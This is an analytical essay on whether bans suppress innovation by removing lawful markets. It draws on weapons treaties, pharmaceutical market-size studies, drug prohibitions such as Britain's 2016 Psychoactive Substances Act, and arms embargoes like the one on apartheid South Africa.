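# Do bans suppress innovation by removing the legitimate market for it?

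## What a ban removes, and how innovation is measured

Governments have outlawed a number of technologies over the past century, and the best documented are weapons, including poison gas, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Such a ban forbids certain acts and also ends the legitimate market, meaning the customers, investors and suppliers who deal in a product only while it is lawful and respectable. A chemical company that filled a government order for nerve agent in 1955 was doing ordinary business, but filling the same order today would be a crime in most of the world. How a ban affects the technology's later development is disputed.

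There are three competing views of how a ban affects innovation. The first is that development slows because the ban takes away the customers and the money that paid for it. The second is that development continues in secret, in another country, or by a different kind of developer. The third is that the ban itself changes little, because governments mostly manage to ban things whose buyers had already lost interest.

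The dispute has come up again over artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that arms control may be possible in specific cases. It considers the problem in light of the long history of attempts to ban or regulate weapons. That history is the best evidence available, but it needs careful interpretation because the word "ban" covers several different kinds of rules and hardly anyone has measured invention directly.

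### Five things a ban can forbid

A rule can forbid people to use a thing, sell it, produce it, develop it, or finance those who make it.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war, and it had no verification mechanism. Production, development and stockpiling all remained lawful, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol*. Invention therefore continued. In 1936, eight years after the Protocol took effect, a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the nerve agent tabun, and the German army took it up. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, agrees that the Protocol did not in itself constrain acquisition, but credits it with making chemical warfare illegitimate and so laying the basis for later treaties that went further.

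A sales ban forbids offering a product for sale but may still allow people to develop, own or use it. When the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, foreign customers lost an American supplier, but American forces kept their mines and could still order more. The moratorium was also easy to set aside. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the international campaign against mines and cluster munitions, records two American transfers to Ukraine in late 2024 that seemingly reversed it.

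Ending production stops the supply of new weapons, but the old stock stays usable and the designs remain on file. The United States made no new mines in the years when successive presidents argued over joining the mine treaty (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but it still had mines to give Ukraine.

A development ban applies at an earlier stage, prohibiting anyone from creating a product whether or not they sell it. Under Canada's landmine law, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, "no person shall" develop, produce, possess or transfer a landmine. An engineer who builds a prototype therefore breaks the law even without a customer. Development is hard to detect, since design work needs no factory and leaves few traces.

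Financing is the most indirect of the five targets of a ban. In 2007, Belgium forbade its banks and funds to finance makers of cluster munitions, a year before there was a treaty against the weapon. Such a law cannot close a plant in another country, but it can make capital scarcer or more expensive for the plant's owner. How much that hurts depends on whether the owner needed outside capital.

Modern weapons treaties ban most of these things together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each ban. If a country signs and its manufacturers then stop work, the cause could be the loss of export customers, the rule against development, or the government's own decision to stop buying. These treaties therefore provide no test of a sales ban on its own.

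### The state as buyer

Weapons are seldom developed like consumer goods, where a firm decides what to build, pays for the design and hopes to earn the money back from sales. A government is usually the main customer and often the only one. It writes the specification, pays for much of the research and the prototypes, and decides how many to order. It also controls whether the maker may export, and in some countries it owns the factory. A programme can run for years this way without a commercial sale.

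An ordinary consumer ban stops trade between willing buyers and sellers, whereas a disarmament treaty binds governments, and the government that signs is the buyer. When a defence ministry gives up a weapon, it withdraws the specification, the research money and the order together, and the manufacturer has no reason to keep building it. A ministry that has not signed can keep its manufacturer in work even after every foreign customer and every bank has withdrawn.

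Cluster munitions are a recent case in which one government order restored the market for a product that had apparently been discontinued. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that monitors have since found evidence of new Israeli production under a three-year contract with the United States. The contract dates from September 2025 and covers manufacture and delivery to the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). Neither country belongs to the treaty banning the weapon.

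Private money and reputation can matter here too. A weapons maker buys explosives, electronics and machine tools from firms that sell mostly to civilians, and those firms may not want to be associated with it. How far such pressures shape military invention is an open question. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), which uses patents to track how military inventions spread, notes that the mechanisms by which military spending affects a country's wider system of innovation are under-studied, despite the large sums involved.

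### The three treaties

The **Mine Ban Treaty** (Ottawa Convention) dates from 1997 and took effect in 1999. It bars members from ever using, developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining or transferring anti-personnel mines, or helping anyone else do so (United Nations Mine Action Service, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). Members must destroy their stocks within four years, but may keep a minimum number for training and for developing ways to find and clear mines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, puts membership at 162 countries in November 2026.

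The **Convention on Cluster Munitions** followed in 2008 and took effect in August 2010. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain on the ground like mines. The convention forbids members to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer the weapon and gives them eight years to destroy their stocks, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) counts 112 full members and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Members include Britain, France and Germany, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel. Lithuania became the first member to withdraw, in March 2025.

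The **Chemical Weapons Convention** opened for signature in January 1993 and, according to the Arms Control Association, entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its first article, as reproduced in *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, as well as "any military preparations" to use them. No major power stayed out. The treaty has 193 members, according to the *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers it. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

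Almost no state can still lawfully buy chemical weapons, but several of the world's largest armed forces can still lawfully buy mines and cluster munitions. If bans suppress innovation by removing customers, the effect should be clearest under the chemical weapons treaty.

### Where the effort goes

Engineers and money released by a ban have to go somewhere, and two of the possible destinations matter for the argument.

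Displacement means that the banned work continues in secret, in another country or with another kind of developer. Substitution means that effort moves to a lawful product that does a similar job. The mine treaty leaves room for substitution because it defines an anti-personnel mine as one set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. That definition excludes charges that a soldier fires by remote command and mines meant for vehicles, even those with a device that explodes when somebody tampers with them. A company could drop the banned type, move the same designers to a permitted one and lose very little business. Whether that counts as suppressing innovation depends on the purpose of the ban. The change may satisfy a campaigner who wants fewer farmers to lose their legs, but it would hardly reduce the total inventive effort, if that was the goal.

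Displacement is hard to establish. ICBL-CMC documents that armed groups have in recent years built their own victim-activated mines in Colombia, Egypt, Gaza, India, Myanmar and Yemen. This could look like production moving from factories to workshops, but a poor armed group might have improvised mines without a ban, because fertiliser and a pressure plate are cheap. Production in a country that never signed the treaty is open to the same doubt. If Russia made its own mines before 1997 and makes them now, its production has not been displaced from anywhere else. Better evidence would be signs that particular work had shifted, such as designers changing employers, drawings changing hands, or an order going to a new country after the old supplier closed.

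### What the available measures count

An ideal study would compare research effort on each weapon before and after its ban, in countries that signed and countries that did not. Nobody publishes such figures, so researchers have to rely on proxies, most of which concern production.

The most common measure is a count of producers. UN News (2025) reported that 18 countries had stopped making cluster munitions, while 17 others still made them or reserved the right to. A year later Human Rights Watch put 18 countries in the second group, counting states that actively produce, keep the capacity to produce, or have never formally promised not to. There was evidence of actual production in the latest reporting period for nine of them. The other nine may have only idle plants or missing pledges, and a country can join the list without building anything. The campaign's list of mine producers is similarly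 mixed, with four of twelve apparently active. "Producer exit" is an equally loose category, since it covers any company or state that ends production, whether or not it promises never to resume.

Statements by companies and governments are weaker evidence than contracts. Israel's 2020 announcement may well have been true at the time, but it did not predict the situation in 2025. A contract at least specifies a buyer and a term. But contracts often become public late, and an order for more of an old design looks much like an order for a new one.

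Treaty reporting is more systematic. Members of the mine treaty must report every year on decommissioning their mine factories or converting them to permitted civilian production. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) explains that members of the chemical treaty declare past and projected activities and expected output at certain facilities. The most closely watched facilities handle chemicals with few uses outside weapons, but the reporting also covers industrial plants working with chemicals that have ordinary commercial uses. These reports are a good record of buildings and quantities but a poor record of ideas, and they will omit any laboratory that a government keeps secret.

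Patents come closer to measuring invention. Patent offices file mines and cluster ammunition under their own headings, so a researcher could compare the number of filings before and after 1997 and 2008. The counts could mislead, because governments can keep military patents secret, state laboratories may never apply for them, and a patent on a fuse may serve a lawful weapon as well as a banned one. Results may also depend on which countries' patents are counted. *The Diffusion of Military Technology* found that stronger protection of intellectual property was associated with more diffusion when the data included patents belonging to American organisations, but the sign of the effect reversed when those patents were left out.

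Where research budgets are public, they measure effort more directly than any other available indicator. But defence ministries tend to publish them by broad programme and classify the sensitive parts. Better bookkeeping would still not distinguish countries that obey a ban from countries that cheat, because both will report zero spending on the forbidden weapon.

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of a weapons ban on patents or research spending. One may exist in defence economics, but it has not entered the debate. *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, examines the bans on biological and chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions for what they might suggest about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It finds that the research is sparse. It suggests that bans could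 strengthen the norm against use and possession and perhaps lower production, but it lists no effect on invention.

A usable study would have to compare work on a banned weapon with work on a similar lawful one, such as anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, to see whether the two diverged after the treaty or several years earlier. An earlier divergence would suggest that buyers had already lost interest in the banned weapon. The study would also have to account for governments choosing whether to sign, since those with the least use for a weapon find signing easiest. Research among members could fall because of the ban, or because they already had little interest in the weapon when they joined. With only three treaties to compare, even a careful study would leave considerable doubt.

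## The view that bans slow development by taking away customers and money

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions have long treated arms makers as ordinary companies that care about orders, credit and reputation. In 1997, months before governments signed the mine treaty, Human Rights Watch called for a "stigmatization campaign" to push American firms out of the mine business. It suggested that supporters buy shares to propose shareholder resolutions, or sell their shares and tell the company why. It also suggested boycotting the companies' consumer products and holding vigils at their plants. It asked universities that had worked on mines to renounce the research, and asked competitors not to fill the gap when a supplier withdrew. By asking this of competitors, Human Rights Watch implicitly conceded that a withdrawal achieves little if a rival takes the order.

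The campaign against cluster munitions also targeted banks. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* quotes Michel Uiterwaal of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation: "Without money there can be no production." By 2017 the campaign counted 88 financial institutions with policies against investing in producers. Ten states had outlawed such investments, and 30 more interpreted the cluster munitions treaty as forbidding them.

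On this view, a treaty makes a weapon disreputable even in countries that never signed it. Amélie Chayer, then acting director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, attributed the American manufacturer Textron's decision to stop producing cluster munitions to growing stigma, although Textron itself cited falling orders as well as the political climate. Her claim is about production, so campaigners need a further argument to show that bans also slow invention. Economists have worked out that argument in more detail, mostly by studying medicines.

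### From lost sales to lost knowledge

Economists call this argument demand-pull, the idea that inventors and firms work on what they expect to sell. Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for it in a 1966 book with a chapter called "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

A firm deciding whether to develop a product compares the profit it expects with the cost of making the product work. Much of that cost is fixed, because a prototype and its tests cost the same whether the firm later sells ten units or ten thousand. A ban, or the prospect of one, reduces expected sales but not the fixed cost, so firms first drop the projects that were barely worth doing. As there is less work, specialists take other jobs and suppliers of unusual parts switch to making other things. Anyone who stays has no production runs or user complaints to learn from, so the next design improves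 less than it otherwise would.

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), put the early steps into a small model of drug research. Firms compete to replace the best drug in a category, and the winner earns a yearly profit π, which is a fixed share of what patients spend on that category. Each dollar of research has some chance per year, δ, of producing a better drug, and the interest rate is r. Firms join the race until the last dollar of research only just pays for itself. Yearly research spending z then settles at

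z = π − r/δ

or at zero if the right-hand side is negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that r/δ comes to $100 million. A market with a yearly profit of $150 million supports $50 million of research. If the profit falls by a fifth, to $120 million, research falls by more than half, to $20 million. At $100 million research stops, even though people are still buying the existing drug. If weapons worked the same way, a campaign would not have to remove every customer in order to end development.

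The equation does not include specialists, suppliers or accumulated skill, and in the model research recovers as soon as the market does. The later steps are therefore a separate claim, and whether a ban's effect is permanent depends on them. If a firm can cheaply reassemble its team, one large order will undo the damage, but if the team has retired and nobody wrote down how to make the fuse, the order may lead only to a slow and costly restart.

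### What market size does to invention

Large markets and frequent invention tend to go together, but this is weak evidence that large markets cause invention, because a good new product also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn therefore studied drug markets that grew or shrank for a reason unrelated to science, the ageing of the American baby boom. They identified which age groups used each category of drug, estimated how population and income changes would affect each category's potential market, and compared the estimates with the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved.

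A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. For drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the increase was between 4% and 6%. These figures look too large, but Acemoglu and Linn explain that a 1% rise in their measure of the potential market came with a roughly 4% rise in actual sales, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales. The results generally held when they controlled for advances in biotechnology and other scientific changes.

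Later work found a weaker response. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* estimates that a market 10% larger brings 2.5% more new treatments. It uses worldwide deaths from each group of diseases and national income to isolate changes in demand. If invention is proportional to sales, a ban that halves a market also halves the number of new products. At the lower estimate, the ban would remove only about a sixth of them, assuming the relationship holds for so large a change.

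A decline in arms research before a treaty is also ambiguous, because it could mean that buyers had lost interest or that firms expected the ban. Acemoglu and Linn conclude that drug research responds to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead. Arms makers who look even a few years ahead might cut their research while diplomats are still negotiating.

Vaccines are a closer parallel to weapons because governments largely determine the demand. In the United States, the official immunisation schedule drives most sales, and the government buys at least half of all childhood vaccines. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein examined three American policies meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products. The government began protecting makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits in 1986, recommended hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and extended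 Medicare, its health insurance for older people, to cover flu vaccination in 1993. Each policy made a better vaccine against the same disease more profitable. Finkelstein used data from 1983 to 1999 to compare clinical trials of vaccines against the affected diseases with trials of vaccines against up to 26 other diseases.

Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 a year, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. New approvals also rose, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. The increase in research spending was modest. Companies spent about six cents more a year on research for each extra dollar of yearly revenue they expected.

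Finkelstein found no detectable effect on the earlier stages, animal testing and patents, though her data on them were poorer and she may have missed one. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, also found no causal link between market size and biomedical research in the decade after Medicare began covering prescription drugs. Demand seems to affect mainly the late, expensive stages that companies pay for. By analogy, a weapons ban might stop most testing but have little effect on research in the underlying chemistry or electronics.

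All of this concerns private firms spending their own money, but defence ministries often pay for research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, studied how government research funding affects private research, using industry data from richer OECD countries and data on French firms. They used predicted changes in defence research spending to separate cause from effect, since governments may favour industries that are already doing well. They found that a 10% increase in government-financed research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad.

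If this also works in reverse, then when a ministry gives up a weapon, its contractors cut some of their own research too, and firms in other countries may do the same. This is the best argument that a disarmament treaty would have a large effect on invention. However, it assumes that the money does not move to a lawful substitute, and industry-wide data cannot show what happened to the cancelled design.

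### Markets that shrank or closed

Nearly all these estimates come from markets that grew or that governments subsidised, so they provide only indirect evidence about bans. A shrinking market may reduce research by less than the estimates imply, because a company that has already built a laboratory and gained the expertise keeps both for a while when sales fall. On the other hand, a ban can remove the whole market at once, a far bigger change than any in these studies, and the threshold in Acemoglu and Linn's model suggests that research could then stop altogether.

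Supporters can point out that some of the evidence covers shrinking markets. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs used mainly by young people got smaller, and fewer new ones appeared. A more direct test comes from pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run the drug plans most Americans use. They used to cover every approved drug, but in 2012 they began refusing to pay for many new drugs when cheaper alternatives existed.

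The blood-pressure drug Edarbi won approval in 2011, and the two largest pharmacy benefit managers excluded it from coverage almost immediately. By September 2013 its maker, Takeda, had decided to sell the American rights but keep those in Japan and elsewhere. Agha, Kim and Li (2022), in *Insurance Design and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, tested whether such exclusions changed what companies developed. They used each drug class's features before 2012 to estimate its risk of exclusion, then compared later development in high-risk and low-risk classes. Development activity fell by 11% for each standard deviation of additional risk. In a 2020 draft of the study, they reported declines at every stage of development, with the largest among early-stage drugs, which is in tension with Finkelstein's finding that early work hardly responded.

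The study cannot show whether total research fell. It measures a decline in risky classes relative to safer ones, and companies may have moved their money from the risky classes to the safer ones. A campaigner against a particular weapon would still count such a shift as success, since the aim is less work on that weapon. The exclusions also fell on drugs with close substitutes, where little is lost by giving up, and the lost projects tended to be the less original ones.

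A more recent case of a shrinking market followed a 2022 American law that made the prices of some established drugs fall sooner. NPC's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026), a brief from a drug-industry research body, reports that the body's earlier work found fewer industry-funded trials of approved drugs after the law passed, but no such drop in government-funded trials. The industry opposes price controls, so it has an interest in that finding. If the finding is right, it fits demand-pull but also shows a limit to it, because researchers who did not depend on sales carried on. A state arsenal might carry on under a ban for the same reason.

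### What drug bans did to lawful research

The international control of psychedelic drugs is the closest thing to a direct observation of a ban. According to *Neuroimaging in psychedelic drug development*, scientists had published more than 1,000 articles on LSD by 1961. The United States banned the drug in the mid-1960s, and most other countries followed. A 1971 United Nations convention placed LSD and similar drugs in Schedule 1, the most restrictive category. Research remained legal with a licence.

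Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, describes the obstacles to research on illegal drugs in Britain. A licence took about a year to get and cost around £5,000, including the required security, and only four hospitals had one. Nutt knew of no company in the world approved to make LSD to the standard required for European trials. When his group could overcome such obstacles, doing so took several years and raised the cost of the research about tenfold.

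Most of this harm came through suppliers and fixed costs, since LSD researchers had few paying customers to lose. Stigma also played a part, because investors often saw work on illegal drugs as condoning drug abuse, according to Nutt. PAX hopes for much the same reaction from banks that lend to bomb makers.

Another explanation for the long gap in psychedelic research is that the drugs had disappointed. *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine* recounts that early studies reported large benefits, but more tightly controlled ones failed to reproduce them. Nutt replies that a recent reanalysis of six early trials found LSD as effective against alcoholism as any current treatment. The research also did not stop immediately, and *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* covers controlled studies from 1965 to 1977. A new programme on psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms,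 began at Johns Hopkins University in 2004, and commercial investment came later. The old data probably cannot show how much of the decline the law caused.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to two of Nutt's later examples, because the research was under way before the bans. His group was developing chemical relatives of MDMA (ecstasy) to treat the involuntary movements of Parkinson's disease when shops began selling similar compounds for recreation. Britain banned the whole family, and the project stopped because not all the laboratories involved could afford licences. A similar ban on relatives of the anaesthetic ketamine halted work on new treatments for pain and depression. Nutt is describing his own field and arguing for looser rules, so his account needs some caution, but the sequence of events is clear. He adds that the banned drugs remained easy to buy from dealers.

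Cannabis is a reverse case, in which sales became legal but research stayed restricted. Between 2000 and 2020 a growing number of American states legalised it, while federal law kept it in Schedule I. The economists Lucy Xiaolu Wang and Nathan Chan compared states before and after legalisation. UMass Amherst's *Not Your Parents’ Cannabis* reports their finding that legalising recreational use nearly tripled cannabis-related patent applications, adding about 4.4 per state each year. Almost all the growth was in commercial products and methods, such as vaporisers and edibles. Medical patents and clinical trials did not increase meaningfully, although an earlier version of the study, *Legalization and Innovation in the Cannabis Market* (Wang and Chan, 2024), had found more trials after recreational legalisation.

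Wang and Chan mainly blame the federal restrictions for the lack of trials, since scientists need the drug to test it, while inventors can patent a vaporiser without possessing any. A ban on sales alone would presumably discourage work on vaporisers but leave clinical trials possible. Weapons treaties also forbid possession, so they should restrict both laboratory research and the market.

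## The view that bans move development into secret or to other places

On the opposing view, a ban mainly stops people who obey the law. Dealers, for example, went on selling the drugs that Nutt needed a licence to study. If customers still want the product, their money goes to whoever will accept the legal risk. That could be a secret state programme (as some governments have run for chemical weapons), a firm in a country without the ban, a criminal group, or volunteers.

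People who hold this view also expect the remaining developers to be worse than those who left. A company with a known brand and other lawful products has a lot to lose from a prosecution, so it stops first. Those who carry on improving the product have less to lose or care less about the risk, and no inspector or insurer looks at their work.

### Four premises

The argument depends on four claims:

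1. Buyers still want the product after the ban and will pay for it.
2. Enough people already know how to make it.
3. Newcomers can start cheaply, without a large plant or rare materials.
4. The authorities are unlikely to catch them.

All four conditions hold fairly well for synthetic drugs. People keep using the drugs after a ban, the chemistry is public, some laboratories fit in a kitchen, and the product can be sent by post. Many other technologies fail at least one condition.

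Demand for a banned product can disappear if buyers switch to a substitute, or if its legality was part of its appeal. For example, an army that can detonate a charge by remote command may not need mines that go off when someone steps on them.

Newcomers have difficulty taking up work that depends on experience few people have. CIA analysts assessing South Africa's arms industry noted that only five countries had successfully produced high-performance jet engines. If all five stopped, a newcomer with money and drawings would still need years to produce one.

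Entry is cheap for makers of improvised mines but not for makers of guided missiles, who need specialised suppliers and a test range. Governments can overcome these barriers by spending more, so they are more likely than criminals to take over expensive banned work.

Banned products are easiest to detect when they need large buildings, conspicuous tests or many retail customers. Seismometers on other continents can pick up a nuclear explosion, and any police officer can walk into a shop. Design work is harder to detect because it leaves few such traces.

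### Britain's ban on legal highs

In the early 2010s, British shops and websites openly sold "legal highs", or new psychoactive substances, which chemists design to imitate illegal drugs without using banned compounds. Whenever a government banned one, producers could alter the molecule slightly and sell the result. *Molecular Mechanisms of Action of Novel Psychoactive Substances (NPS)* reports that some researchers consider the effort to list new compounds the main trigger for inventing more, which would mean that these bans increased innovation.

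Ministers intended the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 to end this cycle by covering the whole category. Since 26 May 2016, it has been a crime in the United Kingdom to produce, supply, import or export almost any substance intended to be taken for its psychoactive effect. The Act exempts research, alcohol, caffeine, medicines and some other products. It left simple possession legal except in prison, so it is close to a sales ban, although it also forbids production.

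The open trade collapsed. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), police forces reported six months after the Act began that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Some of this happened before the Act began, because police and trading standards officers had already acted against the shops. The share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25% in 2015/16 to 13% a year later.

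The online figures are closer to a direct count of displacement. Before the Act, the National Crime Agency knew of 104 ordinary websites that appeared to be selling the drugs from Britain. Their owners took down 38, and another 30 closed for business or removed the drugs. Seventeen said they had moved to the EU, and 19 stayed active. The agency suspended seven of those 19, and only three of the other 12 were still active in August 2017. So about two-thirds of the sellers apparently gave up, and about one in six openly moved abroad. The agency believed that few had gone to the dark web, the part of the internet that hides its users' identities. But the Home Office also cites a European study in which dark-web sales by British vendors dipped around the time of the ban and then grew by more than the EU total.

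Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade, sometimes standing near the closed shops. Researchers writing in The Conversation had predicted that the trade would merge with the existing street drug trade and that use would shift to prisoners and homeless people. A Scottish drugs charity reported that over three years the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, rose from £7 to £12, and that of a gram of stimulants from £10 to £30.

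In the official household survey of England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken one of the drugs in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. The drop came among people who also used other illegal drugs, which the Home Office takes as a sign that price and availability mattered more than respect for the law. By the year to March 2025 the figure was 0.3%, according to the Office for National Statistics report *Drug misuse in England and Wales* (2025). But the survey leaves out prisoners and homeless people, the groups the researchers had worried about. In a survey of Scottish prisoners, the share who had used the drugs while in prison rose from 11% in 2015 to 18% in 2017.

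The evidence on invention is weaker. Government laboratories found eight substances new to Britain in 2015/16 and eight more in 2016/17, mostly in samples collected after the ban. Those numbers are small, and the sources of the samples changed between years. A Welsh service that tests samples people send in found 128 different new psychoactive substances in the year before the Act and 73 in the year after, although it received only 16% fewer samples. The range on sale had probably narrowed, but new compounds kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that producers sell worldwide and still gain by evading other countries' laws. It also cautions that a nationwide ban leaves no comparison group.

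### A ban where the producers were

Britain had banned sales of novel psychoactive substances, but most of the supply came from China. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations controls with the drugs that toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland between 2007 and 2022. British controls usually came first, but detections tended to fall after the Chinese ones. The clearest case is synthetic cannabinoids. China banned many families of them in 2021, and detections fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022. Supplying the compounds covered by the 2021 ban was already illegal in Britain.

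Rock and colleagues did no formal statistical tests because the controls came too close together. They also acknowledge that policing, prices and changing tastes may have contributed. The British Act and a large set of Chinese controls on stimulants came only seven months apart, so their effects are especially hard to separate.

Some work moved after the 2021 ban. The European Union Drugs Agency's *New psychoactive substances* (2025) describes how producers brought out a new family of synthetic cannabinoids that never became widespread. In 2023 police also found a small number of laboratories making synthetic cannabinoids in Europe. These shifts appear to have replaced only a small part of the lost supply, since seizures of synthetic cannabinoid powder in the EU fell from 503 kilograms in 2022 to 10 kilograms in 2023.

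Synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, followed a different course. Seven new ones appeared in Europe in 2024, down from nearly 30 in each of 2014 and 2015. Yet authorities seized or recorded imports of 37 tonnes of cathinones in 2023, mostly from India. Chemists were inventing fewer cathinones while the trade in existing ones grew, so the size of an illegal market is a poor guide to how much innovation it supports.

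Across all types, the number of new substances reported in Europe fell from 101 in 2014 to 51 in 2017 and has since stayed near that level, with 50 in 2025 according to EUDA (2026). *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* attributes the decline mainly to changes in the law. It adds that unusual new structures appeared after Germany banned whole chemical families. Broad bans seem to leave chemists less room than lists of named compounds, but any definition leaves some compounds uncovered. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) still describes a "reactive replacement strategy" in which producers respond to controls with newer drugs.

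Some replacements are more dangerous. When controls in China, Europe and the United States drove out the fentanyl derivatives, highly potent opioids called nitazenes replaced them. Rock and colleagues suggest that British users of banned stimulants returned to cocaine, which was often detected in later deaths. But cocaine detections were already rising before the Act, so the ban can't explain the whole increase.

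### When a country cannot buy a weapon

Some people argue that refusing to sell a country a weapon gives it a reason to develop its own. The country still has the same military needs but has lost the cheapest way to meet them. Its government can go without, find another seller or pay its own engineers to design the weapon. The last option creates a design team that would not otherwise have existed, and that team may later look for export customers. Critics of American limits on selling AI chips to China make much the same argument.

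Hall and Wylie (2010), in *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, examine a small case between allies. The United States refused Australia access to electronic equipment that helps fighter aircraft protect themselves. Australia spent many years developing a substitute, with some success. The United States eventually granted access, and in 2009 Australia gave up its own research on such systems for fast jets. It is disputed whether Australia's work led the United States to change its mind. Hall and Wylie think a domestic programme may put pressure on a supplier, but they warn governments to expect high costs and uncertain results.

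Apartheid South Africa began investing heavily in weapons manufacturing in the mid-1960s, when the government realised that an arms embargo was likely, according to the CIA's *South Africa*, an assessment of how the country evaded the embargo. The United Nations embargo of 1977 added to the pressure. Before then, South African firms mostly made foreign designs under licence and had little reason to develop their own, according to the news agency IPS. The state arms company, Armscor, became the centre of the largest arms industry in Africa. A second CIA assessment, also catalogued as *South Africa* but on the armaments industry, put Armscor's assets at about $1.2 billion and judged that domestic production met most of the army's equipment needs. According to Human Rights Watch, the secret channels that South Africa built to smuggle in technology later helped it sell weapons abroad.

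This is good evidence that an embargo can create an arms industry, but an embargo on one country differs from a ban on a weapon. Other countries still made artillery and armoured vehicles lawfully, so South Africa could obtain foreign expertise through middlemen and false paperwork. It relied on this help most for advanced technology. If every major producer had stopped making a weapon, South Africa would have had fewer experts to hire and fewer parts to smuggle.

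### How development can move and still shrink

Isolation was a serious handicap for South Africa's arms industry, even with a determined government behind it. CIA analysts expected smuggled parts to carry a high markup and skilled workers to remain scarce. They thought Armscor might depend on recruiting foreign engineers, and that the country's small industrial base would make sophisticated weapons extremely expensive. A private group hiding from its own government would have most of these problems and no government money to help solve them. It also couldn't borrow from a bank, advertise for specialists or build a large factory without attracting attention.

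A ban can therefore displace some development while reducing the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawful firms spend £10 million a year developing a product, and that a year of one engineer's work costs £100,000. After a ban, £4.5 million a year remains from people willing to break the law, and secrecy raises the cost of a year's work to £150,000. Development then falls from 100 engineers' work a year to 30.

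| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | £10 million | £4.5 million |
| Cost of one unit | £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Open effort | 100 units | 0 units |
| Hidden effort | 0 units | 30 units |
| Total effort | 100 units | 30 units |

Thirty units now operate in secret and 70 no longer exist. Police who raid the hidden workshops would find an industry that did not exist before the ban, and an official who counts only lawful firms would conclude that development had ended.

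In this example, the total would rise only if the hidden developers had more than £15 million, 50% more than the lawful firms used to spend. Criminals serving a smaller market are unlikely to have that much. A government that feels threatened might find the money, as South Africa's probably did. The case for displacement is therefore much stronger for states than for private developers.

A smaller hidden effort could still do more harm than a larger open one if it is careless enough. In the example, each hidden unit would have to do more than 3.3 times as much harm as an open one before the ban increased total harm. The British drugs that remained after 2016 became more potent, although potency was also rising in other countries. Yet telephone enquiries to the National Poisons Information Service about new psychoactive substances fell from 464 in the year before the Act to 143 in the year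 after it. Enquiries had already been falling, so the Act can't explain the whole drop. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

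## The view that bans succeed only where demand was already weak

Both views so far assume that buyers still wanted the product when the ban took effect. Sceptics doubt this, at least for weapons, because the governments that negotiate weapons treaties are also the customers and are unlikely to outlaw something they expect to need. Production that falls after a treaty might have fallen without the treaty.

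### Gray's paradox

The best-known version of this argument comes from the strategist Colin Gray, who examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the efforts since 1969 to limit strategic nuclear arms in *House of cards* (Gray, 1992). He concluded that these agreements reflected relations between the powers and did little to change them. Countries that expect to fight each other most need limits but are least willing to accept them, while countries on good terms will accept limits but have little reason to want them. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, quotes Gray's verdict that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant."

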